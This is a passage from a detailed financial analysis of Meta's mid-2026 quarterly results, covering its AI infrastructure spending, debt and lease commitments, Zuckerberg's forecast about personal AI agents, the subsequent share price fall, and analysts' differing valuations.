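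Meta's cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt by $6.6 billion at the end of June, down from $22.8 billion six months earlier. Li told analysts that Meta was using more debt to lower its cost of capital, and that long-term borrowing suited long-lived projects.

Meta is also raising money through a data center venture with BlackRock in El Paso. Under the terms Meta (2026) announced on 28 July, funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the data center and Meta owns 20%. The partners will split the cost of buildings, power, cooling and network connections, about $14 billion, in proportion to their stakes. A $12.5 billion debt financing covers part of BlackRock's share. Meta will rent the whole campus, which should start operating in 2028.

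The first leases run for four years, and Meta can extend them four times, up to a total of 20 years. This lets it leave if it needs less computing capacity than it expects. In return, Meta guarantees part of the campus's value. The guarantee starts at about $13 billion and declines over time. If it has fallen to $11 billion and the campus is worth $8 billion, for example, Meta would have to pay up to $3 billion under certain conditions during the first 16 years. The venture spares Meta most of the upfront cost, but Meta keeps much of the risk that demand for the data center will be lower than expected.

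Meta's other commitments grew much faster than its spending guidance. Its commitments for leases that had not yet begun rose from $182.9 billion at the end of March to $279.0 billion at the end of June, according to BTW Media's account of the company's quarterly filing. Contracts it could not cancel rose from $237.7 billion to $349.3 billion. In July it signed about $68 billion more in data-center leases, with terms of 18 to 20 years.

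These sums are not debt, and their present value is lower than the totals because Meta will pay them over many years. Even so, the $96 billion increase in future leases is a better guide to Meta's costs after 2026 than the $5 billion increase in the low end of its capital expenditure guidance. Meta disclosed the leases in the filing, not in the earnings release, so they probably had little effect on the first reaction that evening.

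## Zuckerberg's forecast and the analysts' questions on the call

On 28 July 2026, the day before the results, the *Wall Street Journal* published Zuckerberg's opinion piece *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years. *Mark Zuckerberg Warns Against AI Power Concentration* quotes him as writing that the "defining question" was who would have access to it. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*, he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it, and he thought it dangerous to leave the technology to a few institutions. He argued that if everyone had access, people could start businesses without raising much capital, and there would be more jobs.

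Meta would benefit from more small businesses because it sells ads to millions of them. Zuckerberg said on the earnings call that if Meta helped to distribute superintelligence widely, it would "continue to build a very strong business as well". Most of the analysts' questions were about how Meta would build that business.

### What Meta planned to sell

In his prepared remarks, Zuckerberg called personal agents "the foundation for our next wave of products and revenue lines". He said they would work around the clock on a person's health, relationships, finances or other goals. He expected people to use them mainly through WhatsApp and Meta's other messaging apps, and said they would arrive "soon".

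Meta also wanted to sell AI to businesses, and it already had products for them. Li's main example was the agent that Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, uses on WhatsApp. It handles the whole booking, from choosing a car to payment. In one month, Movida's daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year earlier, and the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. Some customers who booked through WhatsApp might otherwise have booked by phone or on the website, so the 44% may overstate the agent's effect.

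Meta had also begun selling access to its Muse Spark 1.1 model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Li called the initial results encouraging but gave no sales figures. Meta planned to release coding and productivity tools and was considering selling computing power directly.

Zuckerberg expected to charge for agents through subscriptions, prices based on volume and, increasingly, payment by results. Li explained the first two in a second call with analysts that day, Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026). Businesses could send a limited number of agent messages free and subscribe to Meta One to send more. Meta also planned to charge by the token for business agents' messages from 1 August. The rate was $2 per million tokens, according to 360dialog's *Who Bills You for Meta Business Agent Messages* (2026).

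At that rate, a conversation of 10,000 tokens costs a business two cents. Meta would bring in $2 billion a year, about 1% of its 2025 revenue, if a million businesses each had 100,000 such conversations a year, or about 270 a day. Token charges would therefore matter little to Meta's results unless many more businesses used the agents, or used them very heavily.

Meta could earn more by charging a business only when the agent produces a result, such as a sale, as it does with many of its ads. Zuckerberg said this would eventually let Meta run an auction over its compute. He did not describe the mechanics, but the ad auction suggests how it might work. If a bike shop would pay $4 per sale and its agent makes one sale in every 20 conversations, each conversation is worth 20 cents to the shop. A hotel that would pay $15 per booking and gets one from every 50 conversations would value each at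 30 cents. If Meta could run only one of the two conversations, it would choose the hotel's. Both amounts are far above two cents, but Meta would bear the cost of every conversation that didn't lead to a sale or booking.

Zuckerberg did not specify which of these methods would apply to personal agents.

### What the forecast covered

Zuckerberg made the forecast in reply to a question from Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein, not in the prepared remarks. Shmulik said that people in Silicon Valley were building agents while their parents used AI as "a glorified search tool". He asked whether consumers were about to close this gap or investors needed more patience.

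Zuckerberg answered that consumer personal agents would become "an extremely important and massive market". He thought it "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have one in five years, "or whatever period of time you want". He meant an agent that understands a person's goals and works on them 24 hours a day.

Zuckerberg did not say that the agents would be Meta's. Later in the same answer he said it was "almost inevitable that someone does" this, then argued that the opportunity suited Meta's strengths. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* stretched the forecast into an assistant for each of Meta's 3.6 billion daily users. But "billions" could mean as few as two billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, using agents from many companies.

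The date was also loose. Zuckerberg offered five years, which would be July 2031, as an example, so he could miss that date and still maintain that he had been right. MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026) kept this qualifier, but The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* left it out of the headline and opening, which made the forecast sound like a deadline.

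Zuckerberg also did not forecast how much Meta would earn from agents. If two billion people had an agent, and Meta supplied a quarter of them and made $5 a month from each user after costs, it would earn $30 billion a year, more than a third of its operating income in 2025. If it supplied 5% and made 50 cents a month from each user, it would earn $600 million a year, less than 1%. His forecast is equally consistent with both outcomes, so an investor could fully accept it and still not know what it was worth to Meta.

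Zuckerberg's reasons mostly explained why agents had succeeded in coding first. Programmers are technical and will work to make an agent useful. Coding is also "an inherently digital and closed loop activity", because an agent can run the program it has written, see whether it passes the tests and try again. This makes agents easier to train for coding. Everyday tasks often lack such a check. An agent that hires someone to fix a washing machine may not learn for weeks whether the repair was any good.

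Zuckerberg argued that consumers are less forgiving than programmers. Early agents took "a bunch of fiddling", starting with setup in a terminal, a window for typing commands. They could seem magical at first and then break down. A product for billions of people "needs to just work", and he believed Meta was good at building such products. But these problems are reasons to expect consumer agents to be harder to build than coding agents, so the success of coding agents provides only limited support for his forecast about consumers.

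Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had not yet shipped a personal agent, and said this limited what he could tell investors on an earnings call. He had promised much the same product in April, and four weeks before the July call he told employees that agent development was going more slowly than expected. Analysts still had no price, user numbers or launch date to put into their estimates.

### Which product would pay first, and what 2027 would cost

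Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked the first question of the call, which was whether the agents, the API or compute rental would be first to show investors a measurable, material return in 2026 or 2027. Zuckerberg replied that a substantial amount of compute went to training models and the rest to a range of products, and that he expected "meaningful growth in all of these areas". Patton (2026) pointed out in *Investors Are Getting Fed Up with Meta’s Pricey AI Bet* that he did not pick one. If he had, investors could have checked his progress a few quarters later.

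Business agents looked like the nearest source of new revenue, since Meta was about to start charging for them. On the second call, Shweta Khajuria of Wolfe Research asked how much revenue they could bring in. Li described the size of Meta's advertiser base and the demand she saw, but gave no revenue figure.

Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the business market Meta could reach with its existing sales operation. Zuckerberg said business agents were a natural extension of advertising because the customers were the same. Coding and productivity tools, he said, would need "a somewhat different muscle". Meta would have to learn to sell to companies that had never bought this kind of product from it. He promised details later.

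Nowak also asked about capital expenditure in 2027, mentioning public comments about doubling capacity. He was probably referring to an internal memo that Reuters had reported on 9 July. *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis) says that Meta expected to have seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure by the end of 2026, including 3.5 gigawatts it was adding that year. Meta planned to reach 14 gigawatts in 2027, adding twice as much as in 2026.

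Li declined to give a figure for 2027 because infrastructure planning "remains highly dynamic". Doubling new capacity would not necessarily double capital expenditure, since Meta rents some of its capacity from other companies. Still, she said current plans aimed to maximize capacity in both 2026 and 2027, which gave investors little reason to hope for lower spending. For 2028 and beyond, Meta would secure land and power early and decide later whether to buy the chips. This leaves it free to cancel some of the most expensive purchases, though it had already committed to many long data-center leases.

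Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked on the call whether the focus on 2026 and 2027 reflected demand or supply. Li replied that Meta was "demand constrained" and expected to remain so. Meta corrected this to "supply constrained" in a footnote to the transcript, which reverses the meaning, since a supply-constrained company has more profitable uses for compute than it has compute. Li clearly meant this, because she went on to say that even the core business had worthwhile uses for more compute, and she used the correct term on the follow-up call.

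Roytburg repeated the phrase "demand constrained" that evening but correctly explained it to mean that Meta had too little computing power to pursue every profitable use of it. The article also presented the remark as Li's answer to the question about 2027 costs, but she made it much later, in reply to Gawrelski.

No one on the main call asked why revenue growth was about to slow, even though earlier moves in Meta's share price had matched its revenue forecasts better than its spending plans. Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt raised it on the follow-up call. Li gave three reasons, all unrelated to personal agents: the comparison with a strong quarter in 2025, a less personalized form of advertising in Europe, and the effects of enforcing Meta's platform rules.

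### Where the money would come from

Sheridan also asked what mix of debt and equity would finance the build-out. Li called operating cash flow a strength and mentioned more debt and partnerships such as the BlackRock venture. She did not mention selling new shares.

Youssef Squali of Truist Securities asked about issuing new shares on the second call. Li had no plans to announce, but she did not rule it out and said Meta would evaluate "all of the financing options" for 2027. At $586 a share, raising $50 billion would take about 85 million new shares, increasing the total by about 3%. Meta's future profits would have to rise by about as much to leave existing shareholders no worse off.

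Ron Josey of Citigroup asked how Meta weighed its investments against free cash flow. Li said the company wanted to deliver "attractive financial results" and bring shareholders along, but she gave no minimum for free cash flow. Mark Mahaney of Evercore asked why Meta had raised the low end of its capital expenditure range. Li said Meta had simply narrowed the range because less of the year remained.

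### Selling compute or selling intelligence

In May, Zuckerberg told investors that selling compute was "definitely on the table" (Axios, *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business*, 2026). He described it then as an option in case Meta built too much. By July he expected to "grow a large business serving large customers", possibly including sales of compute, and said Meta was getting many offers at a significant premium over its cost.

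He named no bidders. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) had reported early talks with the AI developer Anthropic about a deal worth $10 billion over two years. At $5 billion a year, the revenue would be less than 4% of Meta's planned 2026 capital expenditure. The size of the premium is also uncertain. On the second call, Li spoke of offers at "multiples" of what Meta had paid, which means at least double, but a premium could be much smaller than that.

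Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked why Meta was buying computing capacity from other companies while receiving offers for its own. He suggested the reason might be timing, or a need for different chips for different work. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute* put Meta's agreements to buy capacity from specialist cloud companies at roughly $48 billion.

Zuckerberg answered more generally that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". He thought Meta would be foolish to sell all of its compute for "a short-term profit" when it could build intelligence on top of it and earn a multiple of that. Li said more directly on the second call that renting from cloud companies was the fastest way to get more compute in 2026 and 2027, because they already had capacity and Meta's own data centers took longer to build.

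The bakery chain illustrates Zuckerberg's argument. Suppose an oven costs $20 an hour to own and run, and another baker offers $25 an hour to rent it. The chain would make $5, or 20% of the rent. If it used the oven itself, it might sell $50 of bread an hour and spend $10 on flour and wages, making $20, or 40% of sales. But if it spent the same and sold only $25 of bread, it would lose $5. The chain must also pay to develop its recipes, as Meta must pay to train its models. Selling intelligence therefore earns more than renting out computing capacity only if enough customers want Meta's models and products, and in July most of the new ones had little or no revenue.

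Zuckerberg also argued that Meta could build with confidence because it could always sell the compute directly when that made sense. That option helps if Meta's own products fail while other companies still need capacity, but much less if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because other companies would also have spare capacity and offers for Meta's would shrink. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked Li whether she expected the industry to overbuild. She replied that Meta hoped to use what it was building. Benjamin Black of Deutsche Bank then asked how Meta would choose between using its compute and renting it out. Li said Meta's own needs came first, and she had no definite timeline for selling compute.

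### The lab, its models and the "big bet"

The remaining questions were about whether Meta could build good enough AI. Justin Post of Bank of America asked how Meta Superintelligence Labs was performing a year after Meta hired its leaders, and what lasting advantages it was creating. Zuckerberg said he was "quite happy" with its trajectory and that the lab was training much larger models. He expected the main advantages to come from data and reach, because Meta learns how to improve a product from the way people use it, and a better product attracts more people.

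Meta AI, the company's chatbot, provided some evidence for this. Its daily users had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it with Muse Spark, although Zuckerberg did not give the total. The process had not started for personal agents, because they had no users for Meta to learn from.

Ross Sandler of Barclays noted that Muse Spark 1.1 performed well for its price but was among the cheaper, less capable models. Zuckerberg said he wanted efficient models to handle most requests, which matters because Meta serves billions of people, and more advanced ones to handle the hardest problems. He described the current models as an early stage, since the lab was starting with smaller models and working up to larger ones. Sandler also asked about open models, which anyone can download and run. Zuckerberg expected Meta to release some again "at some point soon", alongside closed ones.

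Gawrelski asked why Meta needed its own frontier models, those among the most capable available, if other companies' open models became widespread. The question bore directly on Meta's spending, because training such models uses a substantial part of its compute. Zuckerberg replied that open models were still weaker and that Meta could not count on other companies to keep releasing them. He also wanted to tune models for personal and business agents, which might need different skills from those that other labs were developing. Meta already built its own data centers, chips and software, and he thought this control made its products better.

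In her prepared remarks, Li had said that Meta's reach should let it offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". She also said that frontier models would open up new markets, but she did not name them or estimate their size. If she was right about Meta's reach, those markets would have to justify much of the extra cost of frontier models.

Zuckerberg ended his answer to Gawrelski by conceding that AI was "a big investment" and "a big bet" for Meta and the whole industry. His "personal bet" was that those who invested in it would be "rewarded and feel very good over time", but he did not say how long that would take.

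## How far the shares fell, and when

Meta's shares closed at $585.61 on Wednesday 29 July, shortly before the results came out. *Microsoft’s best day in markets since 2008* (Choe, 2026) reports that they closed 8% lower on Thursday, which works out at about $539. Meta has a little over 2.5 billion shares, so its market value fell by nearly $120 billion. The 10% fall in many headlines was measured at the lowest prices of Wednesday evening and Thursday morning, before the shares recovered part of the loss.

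### Wednesday evening

Meta published its results within about fifteen minutes of the 4 p.m. close, judging by the time stamp on Patton's article. The shares first fell 4.2%, to $560.85. They were down 8% by the start of the earnings call, scheduled for 4:30, and kept falling while Zuckerberg and Li spoke.

Reports differ on how far the shares fell. Patton gives 12% at the top of the article and 10% in its summary, probably because the summary dates from an earlier version. Roytburg, writing at 8:40 p.m., says the shares fell as much as 10% that evening and that the loss had since shrunk to 7%. The price may have been 12% below the close only briefly, in a few small trades that one data service counted and another left out.

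### Thursday's trading

Meta's shares were down about 9% shortly before the market opened on Thursday (Tolomia, 2026, *The AI trade split Big Tech in half*). They were down 8.9% at around 9:35 a.m., five minutes into regular trading (Choe, 2026, *Microsoft leads stock comeback from Wednesday carnage*), and 9.7% a little later (LongPort, *Meta's stock price plummets*).

The day's low was $524.88, the lowest price since March, according to Trading Economics' *Meta Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026). That was 10.4% below Wednesday's close. Motley Fool's *Why Meta Platforms Stock Fell 10% Today* (2026) gives the same percentage but wrongly dates the fall to Wednesday. The article was online by 10:48 a.m., so the low came in the first hour and twenty minutes of trading. The shares regained about $14 by the close.

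Anyone writing about the fall could therefore choose from a wide range of figures, all measured from the same $585.61:

| Fall | Price | When |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | $560.85 | Wednesday, soon after the results |
| 8% | about $539 | Wednesday, start of the call |
| 10% or 12% | about $527 or $515 | Wednesday evening's low |
| 7% | about $545 | Wednesday, around 8:40 p.m. |
| 9% | about $533 | Thursday, before the market opened |
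| 10.4% | $524.88 | Thursday's low |
| 8% | about $539 | Thursday, 4 p.m. close |

The closing price is the best measure of the reaction. Many more people trade in the regular session than outside it, and those traders had a night to read the results first. Using Thursday's low instead would overstate the loss in market value by about $35 billion.

### What investors knew when they sold

The shares were down 8% before Zuckerberg made his forecast, so it cannot have caused that part of the fall. He had described similar agents in April and written about superintelligence in the *Wall Street Journal* the day before, but investors already knew about both when the shares closed at $585.61.

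The shares were also down 8% at Thursday's close, so they had no net loss between the start of the call and the end of the next day.

The call may still have hurt the shares, because the rest of the market rose on Thursday. If Meta had risen from its price at the start of the call by as much as the S&P 500 did that day, it would have ended the day down 6.4%, or 5.4% if it had matched the Nasdaq Composite. The actual close was $9–15 a share lower, a difference of roughly $23–38 billion, or between a fifth and a third of the total loss. This estimate is rough because the 8% fall at the start of the call is a rounded figure from thin trading. It also includes the effect of everything investors learned or reconsidered after 4:30, not just the forecast.

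Some of the fall during the call may have come before the forecast, which Zuckerberg made in answer to an analyst, after the prepared remarks and after Nowak had asked which AI product would pay off first. Patton connected the continued slide to the executives' failure to answer questions about returns. Mark Mahaney of Evercore, quoted by LongPort, named the "lack of forward guidance" on 2027 spending as one factor. Li declined to give a 2027 figure on the call, but the earnings release did not contain one either, so investors who cared about it could have started selling earlier.

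The shares may also have kept falling because investors needed time to work through the figures. The loss nearly doubled, from 4.2% in the first reaction to 8% by the start of the call at 4:30, before any executive had spoken. Investors may still have been reading the figures after the call began.

Microsoft, which reported the same evening, shows how long a share price can take to react to results. Its shares were up almost 2% while Zuckerberg was answering questions, 8.3% shortly before Thursday's opening and 15.2% five minutes after it. Microsoft's own call with analysts may explain the first part of that climb, but it is less likely to explain the jump at the opening, when the results were more than half a day old.

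The Irish Times headline *Meta shares tumble as Mark Zuckerberg tries to sell his vision* (2026) describes the shares as falling during his pitch for agents, but that timing fits only the last few percentage points of Wednesday's decline. The subheading mentions rising costs and disappointing revenue projections, which investors could read about before the call.

Matching minute-by-minute prices to a recording of the call would narrow down the causes. If the shares had dropped within seconds of Zuckerberg saying "extremely unlikely", the forecast would be a likely cause. But the timing would not show whether investors sold because they doubted that billions of people would use agents or because Zuckerberg gave no launch date or price.

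### The market on the same day

On Thursday the S&P 500 rose 1.7% and the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.8%, so Meta's shares did about 10 percentage points worse than the S&P 500 and 11 points worse than the Nasdaq.

These differences probably overstate the bad news about Meta slightly. Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron contributed most to the S&P 500's gain, and chipmakers were recovering from heavy losses. Micron rose 18.4% on Thursday but was still down 5% for the week. Meta had no comparable rebound to expect, so without its results it might have risen less than the indexes.

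Interest rates had little to do with Thursday's fall. Higher government bond yields raise the discount rate that investors apply to shares. The yield on 30-year US government bonds jumped from 5.09% to 5.20% on Wednesday, after the Federal Reserve's chairman gave few clues about how the bank would fight inflation. By Thursday's close, the 30-year yield had risen only to 5.22%, and the 10-year yield had not changed.

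In the earlier example of a share with a 9% discount rate and 4% growth, raising the discount rate by 0.02 percentage points lowers the value by 0.4%. For the value to fall 8%, the discount rate must rise by about 0.43 points, or expected growth must fall by the same amount. Nearly all of the fall must therefore have come from a change in what investors thought about Meta itself, including how risky it was.

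### Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon

Microsoft's shares closed up 15.5%, their best day in nearly 18 years. Fortune put the gain in market value at $480 billion, about four times what Meta lost.

Investors do not seem to have been rejecting AI spending as such, since Microsoft and companies that supply the equipment rose. Microsoft gained 8%, according to CNBC's *Meta tanks nearly 9%, Microsoft jumps 8%* (2026). Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, told CNBC that Microsoft's $190 billion data center buildout was "beginning to deliver returns". Microsoft also signaled that it might spend more in its 2027 fiscal year. Meta planned to invest no more than $145 billion in 2026. Among the suppliers, the chip designer AMD rose 13%, and Lam Research, which makes machines for chip factories, rose 18% after its own strong results.

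It is harder to tell which difference between Microsoft and Meta mattered most, because there were several:

- Microsoft's profit was higher than analysts expected, and Meta's was lower.
- Microsoft reported strong growth at Azure, its cloud business, while Meta had no cloud business yet.
- Microsoft kept its 2026 spending forecast, while Meta raised the low end of its range.

The last of these is probably the least important, since Meta's change was small and Microsoft had hinted at higher spending later. Visible returns are a more likely explanation. Nearly two weeks before the results, StockStory's *Why Meta (META) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026) quoted the investment bank BMO Capital's view that Meta had the "least visible return on investment story among peers". Microsoft's shareholders could weigh Azure's growth against the cost of the data centers. Meta's shareholders could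 see better ad results, but almost nothing yet from agents or the sale of computing power.

Even a large cloud business did not fully reassure investors. When Alphabet, which has one, disclosed negative cash flow the week before Meta's results, investors sold AI-linked shares, including Meta's. On 23 July, Meta's shares fell as low as $597.22, 4.8% below the previous close, according to *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Trading Down 3.4%* (Hupp, 2026). When Meta reported free cash flow of only $0.78 billion six days later, investors were already nervous about AI companies running out of spare cash.

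Amazon's results cannot have contributed to Meta's fall on 30 July, because they came out after the market closed that day. Amazon said it would spend $220 billion during the year and still not have enough capacity to meet demand.

### How unusual the fall was for Meta

Meta's shares often move sharply after results. July's one-day fall of 8% was large for a company worth about $1.5 trillion, but it was the sixth-largest move after the ten quarterly reports since April 2024, behind three falls and two rises.

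Adjusted for the wider market, the July fall looks slightly worse but still ordinary. Meta underperformed the S&P 500 by 9.7 percentage points on 30 July, compared with 9.6 points after the April 2026 results and 10.1 points in April 2024.

Two earlier falls were much larger in percentage terms. The shares fell 19% in one day in July 2018, when the company was still called Facebook, and 26% in February 2022. The 2018 fall wiped out $119 billion of market value, which Fox Business' *Facebook stock collapse wipes out $119 billion in market value* ranked among the worst single-day losses in history. The dollar loss was almost the same as in July 2026, but the company was much smaller in 2018.

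Meta's shares can also fall this far between quarterly reports. They lost 8.0% on 26 March 2026 and another 4.0% the next day, according to price data from Stock Alarm. By mid-July, StockStory had counted 12 moves of more than 5% over the previous year.

The fall on 30 July added to earlier losses. Semafor's *Meta plunges on AI spending scrutiny* (2026) described it as part of a "historic losing streak". StockStory's figures for 17 July imply that the shares had closed at about $664 the day before. They lost 12% over the next nine trading days, before Meta published its results, and were down 19% by the close on 30 July. A little over a third of that two-week decline came after the results.

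## Whether the spending would pay off: the financial arguments

Most analysts who lowered their price targets for Meta after the July results still recommended the shares. On 30 July, Young and the Invested (2026) counted 55 "buy" ratings, seven "holds" and no "sells". The average target was $784, which was 34% above Wednesday's close and about 46% above Thursday's. Eight days earlier, Benzinga's *Meta AI Splurge Puts Monetization Gap In Focus Ahead Of Q2 Earnings* (2026) gave an average of $825. The two averages cover different groups of analysts, but they suggest a cut of about 5%, smaller than the 8% fall in the shares.

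Some firms had already become more cautious in April. Guggenheim cut its price target from $850 to $800 that month, according to Invezz's *Meta stock sinks 10% after earnings* (2026). J.P. Morgan downgraded Meta to "neutral", its version of a hold, and cut its target from $825 to $725, according to Miami Herald's *JPMorgan downgrades Meta stock* (2026). J.P. Morgan's target was down to $640 by the day after the July results, as shown in its *Continued Ad Strength, But Limited Visibility Into Newer Forms of AI Monetization* (2026). The other figures below come from Young and the Invested, Benzinga's *Why Is Meta Platforms Stock Sinking Thursday?* (2026) and Google's finance page.

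| Firm | Rating after the results | Earlier target | Target after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | Outperform (buy) | about $983 | $885 |
| HSBC | Buy | $905 | $830 |
| Jefferies | Buy | $825 | $825 |
| Bernstein | Buy | $900 (April) | $800 (20 August) |
| Guggenheim | Buy | $800 (April) | $700 |
| J.P. Morgan | Neutral (hold) | $725 (April) | $640 |

Firms with April targets may have changed them again before the results. J.P. Morgan and Scotiabank both rated the shares a hold, but their targets of $640 and $600 were still 19% and 11% above Thursday's close. The analysts disagreed mainly about how far the shares would recover.

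The analysts' ratings are weak evidence that the shares were cheap. In June, South had counted 57 buys and no sells, so results that took nearly $120 billion off Meta's value hardly changed their recommendations. TheStreet Pro, an investment service, did downgrade Meta to a hold in *New Meta Rating as Spending Weighs on Expectations*, and it expected Wall Street to cut its earnings forecasts and price targets for the company. The analysts' reasons are more informative than their ratings because the reasons show which assumptions the two sides disagreed about.

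### When the money would arrive

An investor could agree with Zuckerberg that billions of people would have personal agents and still sell Meta's shares, because the value of the shares also depends on when the profits arrive. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit of $100 is worth about $62 today if it arrives in five years and about $51, or 17% less, if it arrives in seven.

Such a delay alone would lower Meta's share price only slightly unless investors attributed much of the company's value to agents. If they attributed a tenth of it to agents, a two-year delay would lower the share price by 1.7%. The delay could explain the whole 8% fall only if they attributed nearly half of Meta's value to agents.

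Waiting costs more if the company has to keep spending in the meantime. Suppose the product that will earn $100 needs $10 of computing capacity every year until then. Over five years, those payments cost $38 in today's money, which leaves $24 of the $62 that the future $100 is worth today. Over seven years they cost $49, which leaves less than $3 of the $51, so the two-year delay removes almost all of the product's value.

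Matt Maher, chief executive of the technology firm M7 Innovations, thought it was too early for the return on AI to appear in quarterly results. In UC Today's *Meta Q2 Results* (2026), he predicted "continual beatings" for Meta until it could show that the investments worked.

Some optimists accepted that the payoff was unclear for now. Nick Jones of BNP Paribas saw a "lack of clear near-term returns", but the results did not change his case for owning the shares. A later profit is worth waiting for if it is large enough. At an annual discount rate of 10%, $121 in seven years is worth the same today as $100 in five.

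The arithmetic is certain, but the date and size of the profit are guesses. Zuckerberg admitted to employees on 2 July that agent development had not accelerated as expected. That was probably the best evidence about the date, and it suggested a later payoff.

### From billions of users to profit

Zuckerberg forecast how many people would have an agent. Meta's yearly profit from agents depends on three more numbers:

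profit = *N* × *s* × (*p* − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of people with an agent, *s* is the share of them who use Meta's, *p* is Meta's yearly revenue per user and *c* is its yearly cost per user. If *c* is larger than *p*, each additional user adds to the loss.

Running costs matter more for agents than for Meta's existing apps, because an agent that works around the clock uses compute the whole time, while showing one more ad costs very little. In the second quarter, Meta earned $59.4 billion from advertising and had 3.6 billion daily users, which comes to about $5.50 per user per month. At the $2 per million tokens that Meta planned to charge businesses for their agents, $5.50 pays for 2.75 million tokens a month, or about 90,000 a day, enough for nine conversations of 10,000 tokens each.

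At Meta's own price, an agent that used more than this would cost more than the company's average ad revenue per user. Meta's actual cost per token was probably lower than its price, though nobody outside the company knew what it was. Some people would also pay for a subscription.

According to LongPort, Mark Mahaney of Evercore thought the market needed evidence that Meta could make money outside its core business, and he saw none. He thought it was too early to judge how much business agents would add to revenue, even with a million businesses using them. J.P. Morgan also attributed the fall in after-hours trading to limited visibility into AI revenue beyond advertising.

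Nicolas Cote-Colisson of HSBC was more hopeful, because Meta could combine its AI with data on 3.6 billion users. But he thought it was too early to value agents without "more concrete details and timeline", so his $830 price target seems to rest mainly on the existing business.

Citi was more confident about Meta's products after the same results. In *Meta’s AI Product Roadmap Emerging as Compute Scales* (2026), it said it was "incrementally positive" on the product strategy, while acknowledging the debates about capital expenditure, returns and profitability. Citi also considered revenue and the forecast for the next quarter largely in line with expectations, whereas J.P. Morgan called revenue growth and the forecast slightly disappointing. Both banks had the same numbers, so they differed in how much credit they gave to products that had barely begun to earn money.

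Brent Thill of Jefferies kept his buy rating and thought new products could raise returns within a year. But he told CNBC that Meta had not made clear whether growth would come from cloud computing, messaging, AI services or something else. Jim Cramer, a CNBC commentator who still held the shares, wanted Meta to control its costs and make more money from WhatsApp.

Longport's *META's Awkward Spot* argued that Meta's best prospects lay in selling access to its models together with compute. Meta charged roughly 30% of what the leading developers did for a model that could reach the top ten. These sales would still take time to contribute materially to earnings, so the article called the shares worth considering only if Meta's market value fell below $1.3 trillion. That is about $507 a share, 6% below Thursday's close.

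### Advertising as a return on AI

The optimists' best evidence was the advertising business. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson, who was worried about Meta's costs, told clients it was "obvious and undisputed" that AI was bringing significant benefits to the apps and ads. Morningstar's *Meta earnings* (2026) reported that both the number of ads and the price per ad were growing faster than a year earlier. A larger supply of ads usually holds prices down, so growth in both suggests that the ads were working better or demand was stronger.

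Whether this growth paid for the data centers depends on how much of it AI caused. If all of the $72.2 billion that Meta invested in 2025 went to servers that last five and a half years, those servers would have to bring in nearly $18 billion a year after running costs to earn a 10% annual return. That is about $24.50 a year for every $100 spent. Meta's annualized advertising revenue in the second quarter was about $50 billion higher than a year earlier. If AI caused at least 35% of that increase, and the extra revenue brought no other costs, the investment would earn the 10% return.

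The same calculation gives a higher requirement for 2026. If Meta spends $137.5 billion, the middle of its range, the servers would have to bring in about $34 billion a year, or two-thirds of another increase of that size. Buildings last longer than servers, which lowers the requirement, but taxes and researchers' pay raise it. Some of the new compute was for training larger models rather than improving ads, so good returns on earlier spending do not guarantee them on the next $100 billion.

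Meta's costs were also growing faster than its revenue. Expenses rose 42% excluding the legal charge and severance, while revenue rose 28%. Young and the Invested reported the increase in expenses as 46%, but that figure excludes only the legal charge. Nathanson saw "no end in sight" to the shrinking operating margin and blamed depreciation and the cost of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Before the results, Morningstar valued the shares at $850 in *Ahead of Earnings, Is Meta Stock a Buy* (2026). It kept this figure afterwards and called the sell-off an overreaction. A Morningstar fair value is an estimate of what a share is worth, not of where it will trade in a year. Morningstar was not worried by the margin, which was close to 37% without the one-off charges. It expected the margin to stay in the "mid-to-high 30s" for five years as revenue grew and Meta cut costs elsewhere.

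Meta's own guidance implied a 2026 operating margin at or just below the bottom of Morningstar's range. Meta expected expenses of $165–169 billion, and Sharma and Kyal put the consensus for revenue at $253.9 billion after the results, which would give a margin of 33–35%. Only part of the depreciation on 2026 purchases would fall in that year, with the rest coming later. Morningstar's forecast therefore depended on revenue continuing to grow quickly for several years, which was plausible after growth of 28% but far from certain.

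Oppenheimer's analysts were skeptical about this. They raised their estimates for 2027 and 2028 but still expected earnings per share to grow only 4%, and called 17 times expected earnings a high price for so little growth. Analysts on average expected long-term growth of 22% a year. If each rate lasted five years, earnings would reach about 1.2 times their starting level at Oppenheimer's rate and 2.7 times at the average rate. Thill, by contrast, thought the shares could rise without investors paying an unusually high multiple of earnings.

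Sharma and Kyal's S&P Global note of 6 August is confusing about Meta's profit. It opens with the claim that Meta beat the consensus on both revenue and profitability, but further down it lists net income 14.2% below the consensus and earnings per share 14.0% below, consistent with the profit miss the press had reported.

The last figure implies a consensus of about $7.19 per share, the same as Ortutay cited from FactSet, so S&P Global was not using a lower benchmark. Excluding legal and severance charges, operating income did beat the forecast, but Sharma and Kyal did not make this adjustment. The opening claim is most likely a mistake, like their confusion of Meta's expense guidance with its capital expenditure guidance.

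### The missing cloud business

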